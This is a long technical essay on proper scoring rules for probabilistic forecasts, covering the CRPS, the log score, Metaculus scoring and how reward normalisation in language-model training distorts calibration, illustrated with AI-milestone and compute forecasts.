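The last term appears because the share of n answers below the threshold varies by chance. It is smallest when p is 0 or 1, so it rewards the model for making its probabilities more extreme. For n = 12, the model scores best by reporting 6.4% when the true probability is 10%, and zero when the true probability is below about 4%. It therefore does best by leaving out the extreme 4% at each end. *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) uses a version of the CRPS that removes the problem by dividing the sum of the distances by n(n − 1) instead of n². The correction makes little difference with hundreds of answers.

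A common step in the training algorithm, dividing rewards by their standard deviation, has a larger effect. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the subtraction is harmless but that the division can change which probability the model is trained to give, even when the reward is strictly proper.

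Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and the model's answers cluster closely around 20%. Under the Brier score, a small difference between two answers matters four times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. This keeps the honest report best, because the event is four times as likely not to happen. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two cases matter equally. Training then pushes the answers toward about 6% instead of 20%, according to a formula derived by Ye and colleagues. As the answers move down, the imbalance grows and the target falls further.

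In their experiments, a model trained with division by the standard deviation had worse Brier and log scores than one trained without it, and its probabilities were too extreme. It picked the right outcome about as often, so a benchmark that measured only accuracy would not have shown the problem. Park and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation, so that they don't have to rescale the reward for each task. The proof covers questions with a fixed list of outcomes, and nobody has shown how large the effect is for a set of numerical answers, but leaving out the division would be an easy precaution.

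Even without the division, different proper rules can produce different models. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions with five strictly proper rewards. They measured calibration as the average gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened. This gap was 0.110 before training, 0.043 after training on the log score, 0.057 after training on the Brier score and 0.095 after training on a rule that mostly penalises errors near 50%. All five rewards have the same best report, but after 200 training steps some models were closer to it than others. The main comparison used only one training run per reward, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

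### Adding a reward for the right answer

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, combined the CRPS with a reward for correct predictions. Engineers who want faster code for graphics chips often have a language model write thousands of versions, then time each one on a chip, which is slow. The researchers trained a model to predict the timing from the code. It assigns probabilities to eight ranges of speedup, from much slower than a reference program to much faster, and names the most likely range.

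The basic reward is 1 if the named range is correct and 0 otherwise. One version of the training adds 1 − CRPS. The CRPS here is the average squared difference between the cumulative probabilities of the forecast and the outcome at the seven boundaries between ranges. Another version adds 1 − Brier score, which penalizes a miss by one range as much as a miss by six.

A strictly proper score remains strictly proper when a hit-or-miss reward is added to it. The expected reward is the probability that the named range is correct, so it is highest when the model names the range it believes most likely. An honest report already does this, so any other report would worsen the expected proper score without increasing the expected reward. This would no longer hold if the reward also gave credit for neighbouring ranges. As in the influenza contest, the best range to name might then be one next to the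 most likely range, and the model could gain by distorting its probabilities to match.

The table shows the untrained model's results and how each reward changed them. "Speedup found" is how close an engineer would get to the fastest program by timing only the versions the model ranked highest.

| | Speedup found (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Error of the predicted speedup (lower is better) |
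|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 82.9% | 0.441 | 0.64 |
| Correctness only | −1.3 points | −0.031 | +0.12 |
| Correctness and CRPS | −1.1 points | −0.025 | +0.10 |
| Correctness and Brier | +2.1 points | −0.106 | +0.13 |

The CRPS made almost no difference, whereas the Brier score greatly improved calibration. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because the CRPS takes the order of the ranges into account and the Brier score doesn't. The different sizes of the two penalties may explain the result. Suppose the model's best estimate is 50% for each of two neighbouring ranges. If it reports 100% for one of them, its expected Brier score gets worse by 0.25, but its expected CRPS gets worse by only 0.036, because the researchers divide the CRPS sum by seven. The reward for naming the right range is 1, so a penalty of 0.036 is only a weak incentive to report uncertainty accurately. Giving the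 CRPS a larger weight would test this explanation.

The gain in speedup is less certain than the gain in calibration. The untrained model's speedup figure had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across three repeats, which is larger than the 2.1-point gain. In full searches on six programming tasks, the model trained with the Brier score helped find a faster program on three, made almost no difference on one and did slightly worse on two.

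### Cooke's objection

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has long studied expert judgment, doubts that scores like these should be used to compare forecasters. His *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2022) begins with the interval score. Suppose every outcome from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and a forecaster who knows this may choose which interval to report.

| Interval | Stated probability | Expected interval score (lower is better) |
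|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 2% | 0.51 |
| 0.50 to 0.50 | 40% (false) | 0.83 |

The first four intervals all honestly report the same belief. An honest central interval that leaves out a probability of α has an expected score of 1 − α/2, so the forecaster gains by choosing an interval so narrow that it is nearly useless. Even the false claim in the last row, that the outcome has a 40% chance of being exactly 0.5, scores better than an honest 90% interval.

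The solution is for the organiser to set the probability, which Cooke accepts would block the last example. A forecaster who had to give a 90% interval and reported only the point 0.5 would have an expected score of 5. The COVID-19 projects set the quantiles in advance, so their forecasters couldn't choose the probability. The weights in the weighted interval score wouldn't have solved the problem on their own. They multiply each score by α/2, which reduces the expected score from 0.95 to 0.05 for the 90% interval and from 0.51 to 0.25 for the 2% interval, so a forecaster with a free choice would pick the widest interval available.

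The CRPS uses the whole curve, so there is no interval to choose, but Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, still objects that it lets experts make up for worse calibration by being sharper. Suppose outcomes are again equally likely anywhere from 0 to 1. One expert spreads their probability evenly from 0 to 0.7, which rules out 30% of what can happen. A sharper expert spreads it evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, which rules out 60%. Both have an expected CRPS of 0.197.

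The arithmetic is right, but both experts do worse than an honest forecaster who knows the correct distribution. The honest forecaster's expected score is the second term in the formula for the expected CRPS, the integral of x(1 − x) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or 0.167. The first term, the squared gap between the expert's curve and the correct one, adds 0.03 to each expert's score. So forecasters can't improve their expected score by pretending to be surer than they are.

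The two experts tie only because the first expert's range is off-centre, with a median of 0.35 instead of 0.5. If we keep its width at 0.7 but centre it, so that it runs from 0.15 to 0.85, the expected CRPS is 0.174. Narrowing it to the second expert's range, 0.3 to 0.7, raises the expected CRPS to 0.197, so the second expert is penalised for being too sharp.

Cooke is still right that a CRPS average doesn't measure calibration. Both experts score 0.197, but their forecasts would mislead a reader in different ways. The first expert's central 90% interval would contain 63% of outcomes, and nearly all the rest would fall above it. The second expert's would contain 36%, and the rest would fall equally often above and below it. Someone could correct the first expert's forecasts by moving them up and widening them, and the second's by widening them alone, but couldn't tell from the score which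 correction to make.

Cooke's other example is a forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. The Brier score is 0.25 on every toss, whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the forecast was wrong. If all 100 tosses landed heads, a rival who had said 90% would have scored 0.01 on each, so the Brier score can show which of two forecasters did better, but not that a lone forecaster's probabilities are wrong.

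That requires a separate check, such as a histogram of the height of each forecast curve at its outcome. For the first expert, 37% of the heights would fall in the top tenth of the scale and 7% in each of the other tenths. For the second, 34% would fall in each end tenth and 4% in each tenth between. Wang and colleagues report a calibration error alongside the Brier score for the same reason, and Qin and Andriushchenko report coverage alongside their interval score. But forecasters can manipulate both calibration error and coverage, so neither should determine the winner.

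## Metaculus and forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone

Forecasters on Metaculus, the platform that hosts the question about the first general AI system, draw a whole distribution for a number or a date. Metaculus scores them on the height of the curve at the value that occurs. Unlike the CRPS, this score gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome.

### The log score for a density

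When a quantity can take any value in a range, each exact value has a probability of zero, so an ordinary log score wouldn't work. Metaculus uses the *density* instead, which is the probability per unit near a value. If f(y) is the forecast's density at the outcome, then

log score = ln f(y),

and higher scores are better. A density can be greater than 1, so this score can be positive.

The log score of a date forecast depends on the unit of time. If a forecaster spreads 40% evenly over 2027 and the milestone is reached that year, the density is 0.4 per year or 0.033 per month, and the log score is −0.92 or −3.40. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the same in any unit. Another forecaster who spread 8% evenly over 2027 would score 1.61 lower either way, because the first forecaster's density is five times as high.

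Metaculus avoids the problem by rescaling every question's range to run from 0 to 1, so a flat forecast has a density of about 1 everywhere. Suppose a question covers the ten years from 2025 to 2034, and a forecaster gives 40% to 2027, spreads another 40% evenly over the other nine years, and leaves 20% for later dates.

| When the milestone arrives | What Metaculus scores | Log score (higher is better) |
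|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Density of 4.0 | 1.39 |
| Any other year from 2025 to 2034 | Density of 0.44 | −0.81 |
| After 2034 | Probability of 20% | −1.61 |

In the last row, Metaculus scores the forecast as an answer to the yes-or-no question "Will the date be after the end of the range?" The score doesn't depend on how the 20% is spread over later years, so forecasters who expect 2040 and 2090 get the same score. Mixing densities and probabilities does no harm, because changing the units adds the same constant to everyone's score for an outcome inside the range, and forecasters can't affect that constant.

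For its leaderboards, Metaculus converts the log score into a Baseline score. It subtracts the flat forecast's log score, divides by 2 and multiplies by 100. The forecaster in the table would get about +72 if the milestone arrived in 2027. Scores can range from −230 to +183.

### Does the floor change the best report?

The score can't go below −230 because Metaculus adds a flat layer with a height of 0.01 to every forecast. FluSight avoided scores of minus infinity by cutting off low scores, which made its rule improper. Metaculus raises the density instead, and whether its rule is proper depends on who adds the layer.

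Suppose forecasters could submit any curve, and Metaculus then mixed in 1% of a flat distribution before scoring it. The mixing would act like the blurring in the influenza score, and forecasters would do best to submit a curve that matched their belief after it was mixed. A forecaster who gave a 5% chance to the later half of the range would do best to report 4.5%. The rule would therefore be improper, though the gain from misreporting would be only 0.0002, or a hundredth of a point on the Baseline scale.

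The developer documentation describes a different arrangement, in which Metaculus restricts what people may submit. A forecast consists of 201 heights on the cumulative curve, and each of the 200 steps between them must rise by at least 0.00005, which adds up to the 1%. Metaculus then scores the submitted curve itself, so the rule is strictly proper among the curves that Metaculus allows: a forecaster whose belief satisfies the limits gets the best expected score by submitting that belief. Someone who thinks part of the range is impossible still has to put a little probability there, but this lowers their score by at most about 0.01, or half a point on the Baseline scale.

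The limit on sharpness can matter more. A forecaster can put a probability of at most 0.2 on any one step, so they have to spread their forecast over at least five steps. This has little effect on a question that covers two years, but Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International* (2021) accepts dates up to December 2099. If its range starts in 2021 and the steps are equal, each step is nearly five months long, and a forecaster who is certain about the month can put only 20% on the step that contains it.

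### Should a near miss earn credit?

A score is *local* if it depends only on the probability or density that the forecast gave to the outcome. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) explains that the log score and its rescaled versions are the only smooth, proper local scores for continuous quantities. The CRPS isn't local, because it also depends on how far the rest of the probability is from the outcome.

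When Metaculus redesigned its scores in 2023, it considered both kinds and asked its users which they preferred. Many found it counterintuitive that a local score doesn't reward forecasts for being closer to the outcome, but many also found the alternative unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks. Users were fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the local score, which is a little simpler and which it had always used. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus preferred the log score to the Brier score because the log score is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and one of the platform's main aims is to forecast unlikely events with large consequences.

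Forecasts with two peaks provide the best argument for a local score. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance each to 2028 and 2031, and another gives a 50% chance each to 2027 and 2029. The milestone arrives in 2028. The first forecaster gets a CRPS of 0.75, and the second gets a better (lower) score of 0.50 despite having ruled out 2028. Du gives a similar example and considers it a serious flaw in the CRPS, which always gives a forecast its best score when the outcome is at the median, even if the forecast puts no probability there.

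In the opposite case, two forecasters both give 2028 a 2% chance. The first puts the remaining 98% on 2029, the second puts it on 2045, and the milestone arrives in 2028. Their log scores are both −3.91, but their CRPS values are 0.96 and 16.3. Anyone planning around the first forecast would have been much better off than with the second.

The log score has two other advantages. A difference in log scores is easy to interpret, because a lead of 0.69 means that one forecaster gave the outcome twice the density that the other did. The log score also ranks forecasts the same way after the quantity is transformed. Du compares two forecasts of wind speed, then cubes the speeds to get wind power. For some outcomes, one forecast has the better CRPS for speed and the other has the better CRPS for power.

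In practice, a score that depends on one point of the curve can be noisy. A co-author of Metaculus' review of its AI forecasts made this argument in reply to a reader, but personally found local scores more intuitive. The noise would average out over hundreds of questions, but few AI milestones resolve in any one year.

The two scores also treat overconfidence differently. Suppose the error in a forecast date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. A forecaster who is too cautious reports a standard deviation of two years, and one who is too confident reports six months.

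| Reported standard deviation | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −1.74 | 0.66 |
| 1 year (correct) | **−1.42** | **0.56** |
| 6 months | −2.23 | 0.61 |

Both scores are proper, so they rank the correct forecast first, but they differ in which mistake they penalise more. The log score's harsher penalty for overconfidence seems an advantage for AI milestones, where surprises are common and a confident wrong date can be harmful.

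### How Metaculus did on AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus reviewed the AI questions it had resolved, including 88 about numbers or dates, on which 1,114 people had made 13,683 predictions. It scored the number and date questions with the CRPS and rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1, so a single-number forecast that missed by a tenth of the range would score 0.1. It scored the yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, and lower is better for both scores.

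| Forecast | 88 numeric and date questions (CRPS) | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | **0.096** | 0.207 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.103 | **0.182** |
| Flat distribution, or always 50% | 0.172 | 0.25 |

The Community Prediction is a median of forecasters' predictions that gives more weight to recent ones. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the result more extreme, because groups of forecasters tend to be too cautious. This helped on the yes-or-no questions and hurt slightly on the numeric ones.

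On the numeric questions, the Community Prediction had a log score of 0.969 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.842. Higher log scores are better, so the Community Prediction was ahead on both measures, although a reader of the review thought that the log score reversed the order. Its lead was clearer on the log score, and one of the authors gave overconfidence as the main reason. On the questions that went worst, the community was already too confident, and the Metaculus Prediction was even more so.

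Metaculus concluded that its forecasters had done better on numeric questions than on yes-or-no ones. The raw scores can't establish that, because the CRPS for a numeric question is an average of Brier scores over every threshold in the range, and many of those thresholds are easy. For example, if a milestone is expected in 2030, almost every forecaster would score well on whether it arrives by 2022. The improvement over the baseline is a fairer comparison, and it was also larger for numeric questions, at 44% against 17%.

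However, the flat baseline is easy to beat. It would score 0.173 if every outcome fell a fifth of the way along its range, so a score of 0.172 could mean that the ranges extended much too far in one direction. A forecaster could then have beaten the baseline without knowing much about AI.

A more recent study of a different group, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, compares the median forecasts of 421 people, made around the start of 2025, with what happened by the end of the year.

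| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
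| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close, but the forecast of revenue was too low by almost half. Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. If the outcomes were independent and each had an even chance of exceeding the median, at least five would do so 23% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the group tended to forecast too low. The medians alone don't show whether revenue of $30.4 billion was outside the range that forecasters thought plausible.

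### Scoring milestones that haven't arrived

Metaculus could review only the questions it had resolved. This is a particular problem for questions about when something will happen, because they usually resolve early only if the event happens early. Suppose Metaculus asked about ten milestones in 2022 and somebody checks the forecasts in 2026. Only the milestones that have arrived have dates to compare with the forecasts, and scoring just those would leave out the milestones that take longer.

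Suppose one forecaster gave each of the ten milestones a 30% chance of arriving by 2026, a rival gave each a 90% chance, and three arrived by then.

| Milestones scored | Total log score of the forecaster who said 30% | Total log score of the rival who said 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The three that arrived | −3.6 | **−0.3** |
| The seven that didn't | **−2.5** | −16.1 |
| All ten | **−6.1** | −16.4 |

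The first forecaster was exactly right about how many would arrive, but loses badly if the organiser scores only the arrivals. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain why this happens with any proper score. If an organiser multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the best report is no longer the forecaster's belief g(y) but a distribution proportional to

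w(y) × g(y).

Scoring forecasts only when the milestone arrives before the deadline gives dates before the deadline a weight of 1 and later dates a weight of 0. Forecasters then get the best expected score by putting all their probability before the deadline, so someone who believes there is a 30% chance of arrival by then would score best by reporting 100%.

Lerch and colleagues also tested this in a simulation. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another shifted the same forecasts upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster had a CRPS of 0.46 and the second 2.05 (lower is better). When the researchers scored only the highest 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster did better, with 0.79 against 0.96.

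Newspapers do something similar when they celebrate an economist who predicted a crash without asking how many other crashes that economist predicted. The equivalent in AI is to look back at a breakthrough and ask who predicted it. Analysts can safely select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, they can take every milestone to which a forecaster gave less than a 10% chance and count how many arrived.

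### Making "not yet" an outcome

The remedy is to set a scoring date in advance and treat "not yet" as one of the possible outcomes. If the milestone has arrived by then, the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the density they gave to its date. If it hasn't, the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to later dates. Metaculus uses the same formula for dates outside a question's range. Lerch and colleagues describe a general version, the censored likelihood score, which is proper.

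An organiser who wants to reward near misses can adapt the CRPS in a similar way, by adding up the squared gaps only up to the scoring date. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in each of 2026, 2027 and 2028, and another gives 30% for each year. The organiser scores both at the end of 2028, using one threshold at the end of each year.

| Situation at the end of 2028 | Log score, 10% a year | Log score, 30% a year | Shortened CRPS, 10% a year | Shortened CRPS, 30% a year |
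|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | **−0.36** | −2.30 | **0.14** | 1.26 |
| Arrived in 2027 | −2.30 | **−1.20** | 1.14 | **0.26** |

The organiser can start scoring before 2028. The first forecaster's 70% chance of "not yet" is the product of three yearly probabilities: 90% that the milestone doesn't arrive in 2026, 88.9% that it doesn't arrive in 2027 if it hasn't already, and 87.5% for 2028 on the same condition. Scoring each year as it ends therefore gives the same total of −0.36. The organiser can score a forecast that runs to 2100 year by year in the same way.

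Question writers can also include "not yet" among the answers. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) lists "2028 or later" alongside the individual years. At one point the community gave that option 35.8%. The probabilities for the four options still open added up to 108.6%, which is possible because forecasters answer each one as a separate yes-or-no question.

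None of these methods rewards forecasters for knowing what will happen after the scoring date. With a later date, the scores would reflect more of that knowledge, but the organiser would have to wait longer for them.

### Questions that resolve early

Metaculus forecasters can change their forecasts while a question is open, and their score is an average over that whole period. Forecasters can exploit this because many milestone questions can end early only with a Yes. A question about whether another person will land on the Moon before 2030 could resolve Yes next year, but it can't resolve No until 2030.

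Metaculus illustrates the problem using the example of Alex, who wants to forecast whether they will be fired this year. Alex has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and being fired on the spot. If Alex passes, there is a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% for the remaining 51 weeks. Alex could instead try to game the score by reporting 99% this week and 5% afterwards.

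| How Metaculus could average the score | Expected score if honest | Expected score if gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Only over the time before the question resolves | +36 | **+68** |
| Over the whole planned year, with zeros after it resolves | **+56** | +48 |

Under the first method, this week's forecast determines the whole score if the review goes badly, but only one fifty-second of it if Alex keeps the job. The weight depends on the outcome, which is the mistake Lerch and colleagues warn about, and the best report for this week would be about 93%. Under the second method, which Metaculus uses, this week counts for one fifty-second whatever happens, and Alex does best by reporting an honest forecast.

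Forecasters complain about this when they were right but got a small score. If Alex says 99% and is fired this week, the score is only +2. The effect is even stronger for distant milestones. The question about open-source AI and the Olympiad opened in 2021 and is due to close in 2100. If it resolved after five years, even a forecaster who had earned the maximum of +183 throughout would end up with about +12. When the closing date is far too late, forecasters still score best on average by reporting what they believe, but they have little reason to spend time on the question.

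Metaculus also has a "spot" score, which uses only the forecast standing at a particular moment. Fixing the moment in advance avoids the weighting problem, and people who were right early keep their full score. But the score gives forecasters no reason to update their forecasts after that moment.

### The Olympiad gold medal of July 2025

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. This was just enough for a gold medal. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022, had asked when AI would reach that standard. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts in the field 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right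 and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

The superforecasters' log score is −3.77 and the experts' is −2.45, so the experts did better by 1.32. If AI hadn't won gold, the superforecasters would have done better, but only by 0.07. To make up for this question, they would need about 20 like it where the event doesn't happen. The experts' 8.6% is the better forecast if events like this happen more than about 5% of the time.

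A single surprise can't show that 2.3% was the wrong probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who often gives events a 2.3% chance will see about one in 43 of them happen. The experts gave this outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the other group did, so someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now be about 79% confident in the experts.

The other AI results from the tournament are more telling, because they point the same way.

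| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But better language models raise scores on all these tests at once, so the results are closer to one large surprise about the speed of AI progress than to four separate ones. Both groups still clearly underestimated that speed, the superforecasters by more.

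However, over all 38 resolved questions, including ones about climate technology and weapons, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts also expected faster progress in green technology, which made their forecasts less accurate there. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. In the tournament, people's accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks such as human extinction. The Olympiad result therefore gives little guidance about whose forecasts for 2100 to trust.

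Luck also affected the date. The contest usually has two hard problems, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the 2025 exam had only one, which was exceptionally hard and which neither model solved. The other five were easy or of medium difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. With a more typical exam, the same models might have missed gold, and the milestone might have arrived a year later. Moving the date by a year can change a log score a great deal, but it changes the CRPS by at most one year.

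The log score would also have rewarded forecasters for knowing the calendar, which has nothing to do with AI. The Olympiad takes place every July, so a forecaster could put all of each year's probability on that month. On a question with monthly steps, this would give July 2025 twelve times the density of a forecast that spread the same probability evenly over the year, a lead of 2.48 in log score. That is nearly twice the experts' lead over the superforecasters. The two forecasts would have nearly the same CRPS.

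The wording of a milestone matters too. The July announcements concerned experimental models, so they didn't settle Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* or the question about open-source AI, for which the community's median in early 2025 was April 2026. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a public bet about the Olympiad, one side distinguished the main claim from a claim about solving the hardest problem, which it gave a 4% chance. AI won gold in 2025 without solving that year's hardest problem.

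### When the benchmark changes

Many AI milestones are thresholds on a benchmark, and benchmarks change, whereas the Olympiad is at least the same kind of contest every year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models that METR measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its test. On a logarithmic scale, the differences between models were about 1.2 times as large on the newer version, so two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 2 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one.

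Suppose a question asks when the best time horizon will be eight times today's, and horizons on the old version double every six months. If both versions give the same horizon today, the answer is 18 months on the old version and about 15 months on the new one, where horizons grow an estimated 1.2 times as fast. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, but the forecaster would still need to know which version counts, because otherwise the question has two correct answers.

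Reported outcomes can also be corrected later, and some questions turn out to have no answer. Epoch AI first gave the 2025 outcome on OSWorld as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The survey that included the OSWorld question also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people. That question had no answer because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories in April 2025.

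Cancelling such a question is fair if the cancellation has nothing to do with the outcome. But organisations often replace a benchmark because models have become too good at it. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that a model will reach 90% on a test by 2028, but expects the test's owners to withdraw it early in half of the cases where a model would have reached that score. If the question isn't cancelled, the chance of a Yes is only one in three, so the best report is 33%. The organiser can prevent this by stating in the question which version of the test counts and who will keep running it if its owners stop.

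## Forecasts of AI compute across orders of magnitude

A forecasting question about AI compute needs to specify a scale, because the numbers can differ by factors of thousands. Epoch AI estimates that the trend in training compute for leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. It puts growth at fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over three years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by 64 and sixfold growth by 216, so the ends of even this fairly narrow interval give forecasts that differ by more than a factor of three.

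Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the world's supply of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

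Nearly all of these figures are estimates, because companies seldom publish exact numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its researchers estimate the compute used to train a model. If they know the model's size and training data, they can calculate the number of operations, which for a typical language model is 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data. Otherwise they multiply the number of chips by the training time and the chips' top speed, then by the share of that speed achieved in practice, usually 30% to 50%. If they don't know the hardware either, they can infer compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

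Each entry in the database has a label that stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | 90% interval | Interval for an estimate of 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | 3.3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Likely | A factor of 10 either way | 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 either way | 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁸ |

The labels can overstate uncertainty. GPT-4's entry is marked "Speculative", but *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of large training runs, gives it a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is much narrower than the label implies.

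### How the unit decides the winner

Suppose two forecasters each estimate the compute used in two training runs, and the true values are 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Forecaster A overestimates the small run by a factor of ten and the large run by 10%. Forecaster B gets the small run exactly right and overestimates the large run by 20%.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the run of 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
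| Answer for the run of 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Average error in operations (lower is better) | **5.5 × 10²⁵** | 10 × 10²⁵ |
| Average error in powers of ten (lower is better) | 0.52 | **0.04** |

A has the lower raw error, but B has a much lower error on the log scale. The small run barely affects the raw error. A could have forecast 10²⁶ for that run, a hundred times too high, and still had the lower raw error.

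Either ranking can be right, depending on what the forecasts are for. For someone planning electricity supply, B's error matters far more, because 20% of the large run is as much computation as 200 of the small runs. For someone judging how well each forecaster understands the growth of AI, A's tenfold error is more serious, because at fivefold growth a year a factor of ten is about 17 months of growth, while 20% is about six weeks.

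### Which changes of scale keep a score proper

Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest if the organiser commits beforehand to scoring the logarithm of compute. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the largest run will use less than 5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is the same as giving a 25% chance that the base-10 logarithm of the outcome will be below about 26.7. Every other quantile converts in the same way, and so does the whole cumulative curve. The quantile loss and the CRPS are proper for any quantity, including the logarithm of compute. Forecasters can still submit ordinary numbers and let the organiser convert them.

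The honest report is therefore the same on both scales, although the same mistake can receive a different penalty on each. With squared error, the best single-number forecast depends on the scale, because the logarithm of a mean isn't the mean of the logarithms. Take a forecaster whose belief is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 10²⁷ and a 90% interval that extends a factor of 3 either way. The answer that minimises their expected squared error is 1.25 × 10²⁷ on the raw scale and 10²⁷ on the logarithmic scale. The median, 10²⁷, minimises expected absolute error on both.

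Dividing the score by the outcome also makes errors relative, but it makes the score improper. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, warn against it because the divisor isn't known when the forecast is made. Forecasters then do best by giving small outcomes more weight than they believe is right, much as they did best to guess low under relative error for single numbers. If the organiser divides the CRPS by the outcome, the forecaster with the median of 10²⁷ does best to shift the whole distribution down until its median is about 6.4 × 10²⁶, a value the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding.

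An organiser could safely divide both the forecast and the outcome by a past value, such as today's record. This would turn a question about the number of operations into one about growth since today.

Bosse and colleagues suspect that dividing by something taken from the forecast, such as its mean, can also make a score improper, but they know of no general theory. This is easy to check when the forecast is a single number. If the organiser divides the absolute error by the forecaster's answer, a higher answer also increases the divisor, and the same forecaster does best by answering about 1.56 × 10²⁷.

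Taking the logarithm of the CRPS, instead of computing the CRPS on logarithms, rewards overconfidence, because a CRPS very close to zero then improves the score enormously. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the correct standard deviation on the logarithmic scale was 1, but forecasters scored best under this method by reporting 0.9.

### Why the log score avoids the choice

The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the same whether compute is measured in operations or in powers of ten, just as it was the same for dates in months and in years. Each forecaster's density at the outcome is the probability they put on a very narrow slice of values around it, divided by the width of the slice. Changing the scale changes the width but not the probability. The width is the same for both forecasters, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

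Suppose one forecaster spreads their probability evenly over the two powers of ten from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, and another spreads it evenly over the four from 10²⁵ to 10²⁹. If the outcome is 10²⁷, the first forecaster's density there is 0.5 per power of ten and the second's is 0.25.

| Scale | Narrower forecast | Wider forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of ten | −0.69 | −1.39 | 0.69 |
| Operations | −63.70 | −64.39 | 0.69 |

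The conversion lowers both scores by 63.0. This amount depends on the outcome, so the scores are comparable only if both forecasters answer the same questions.

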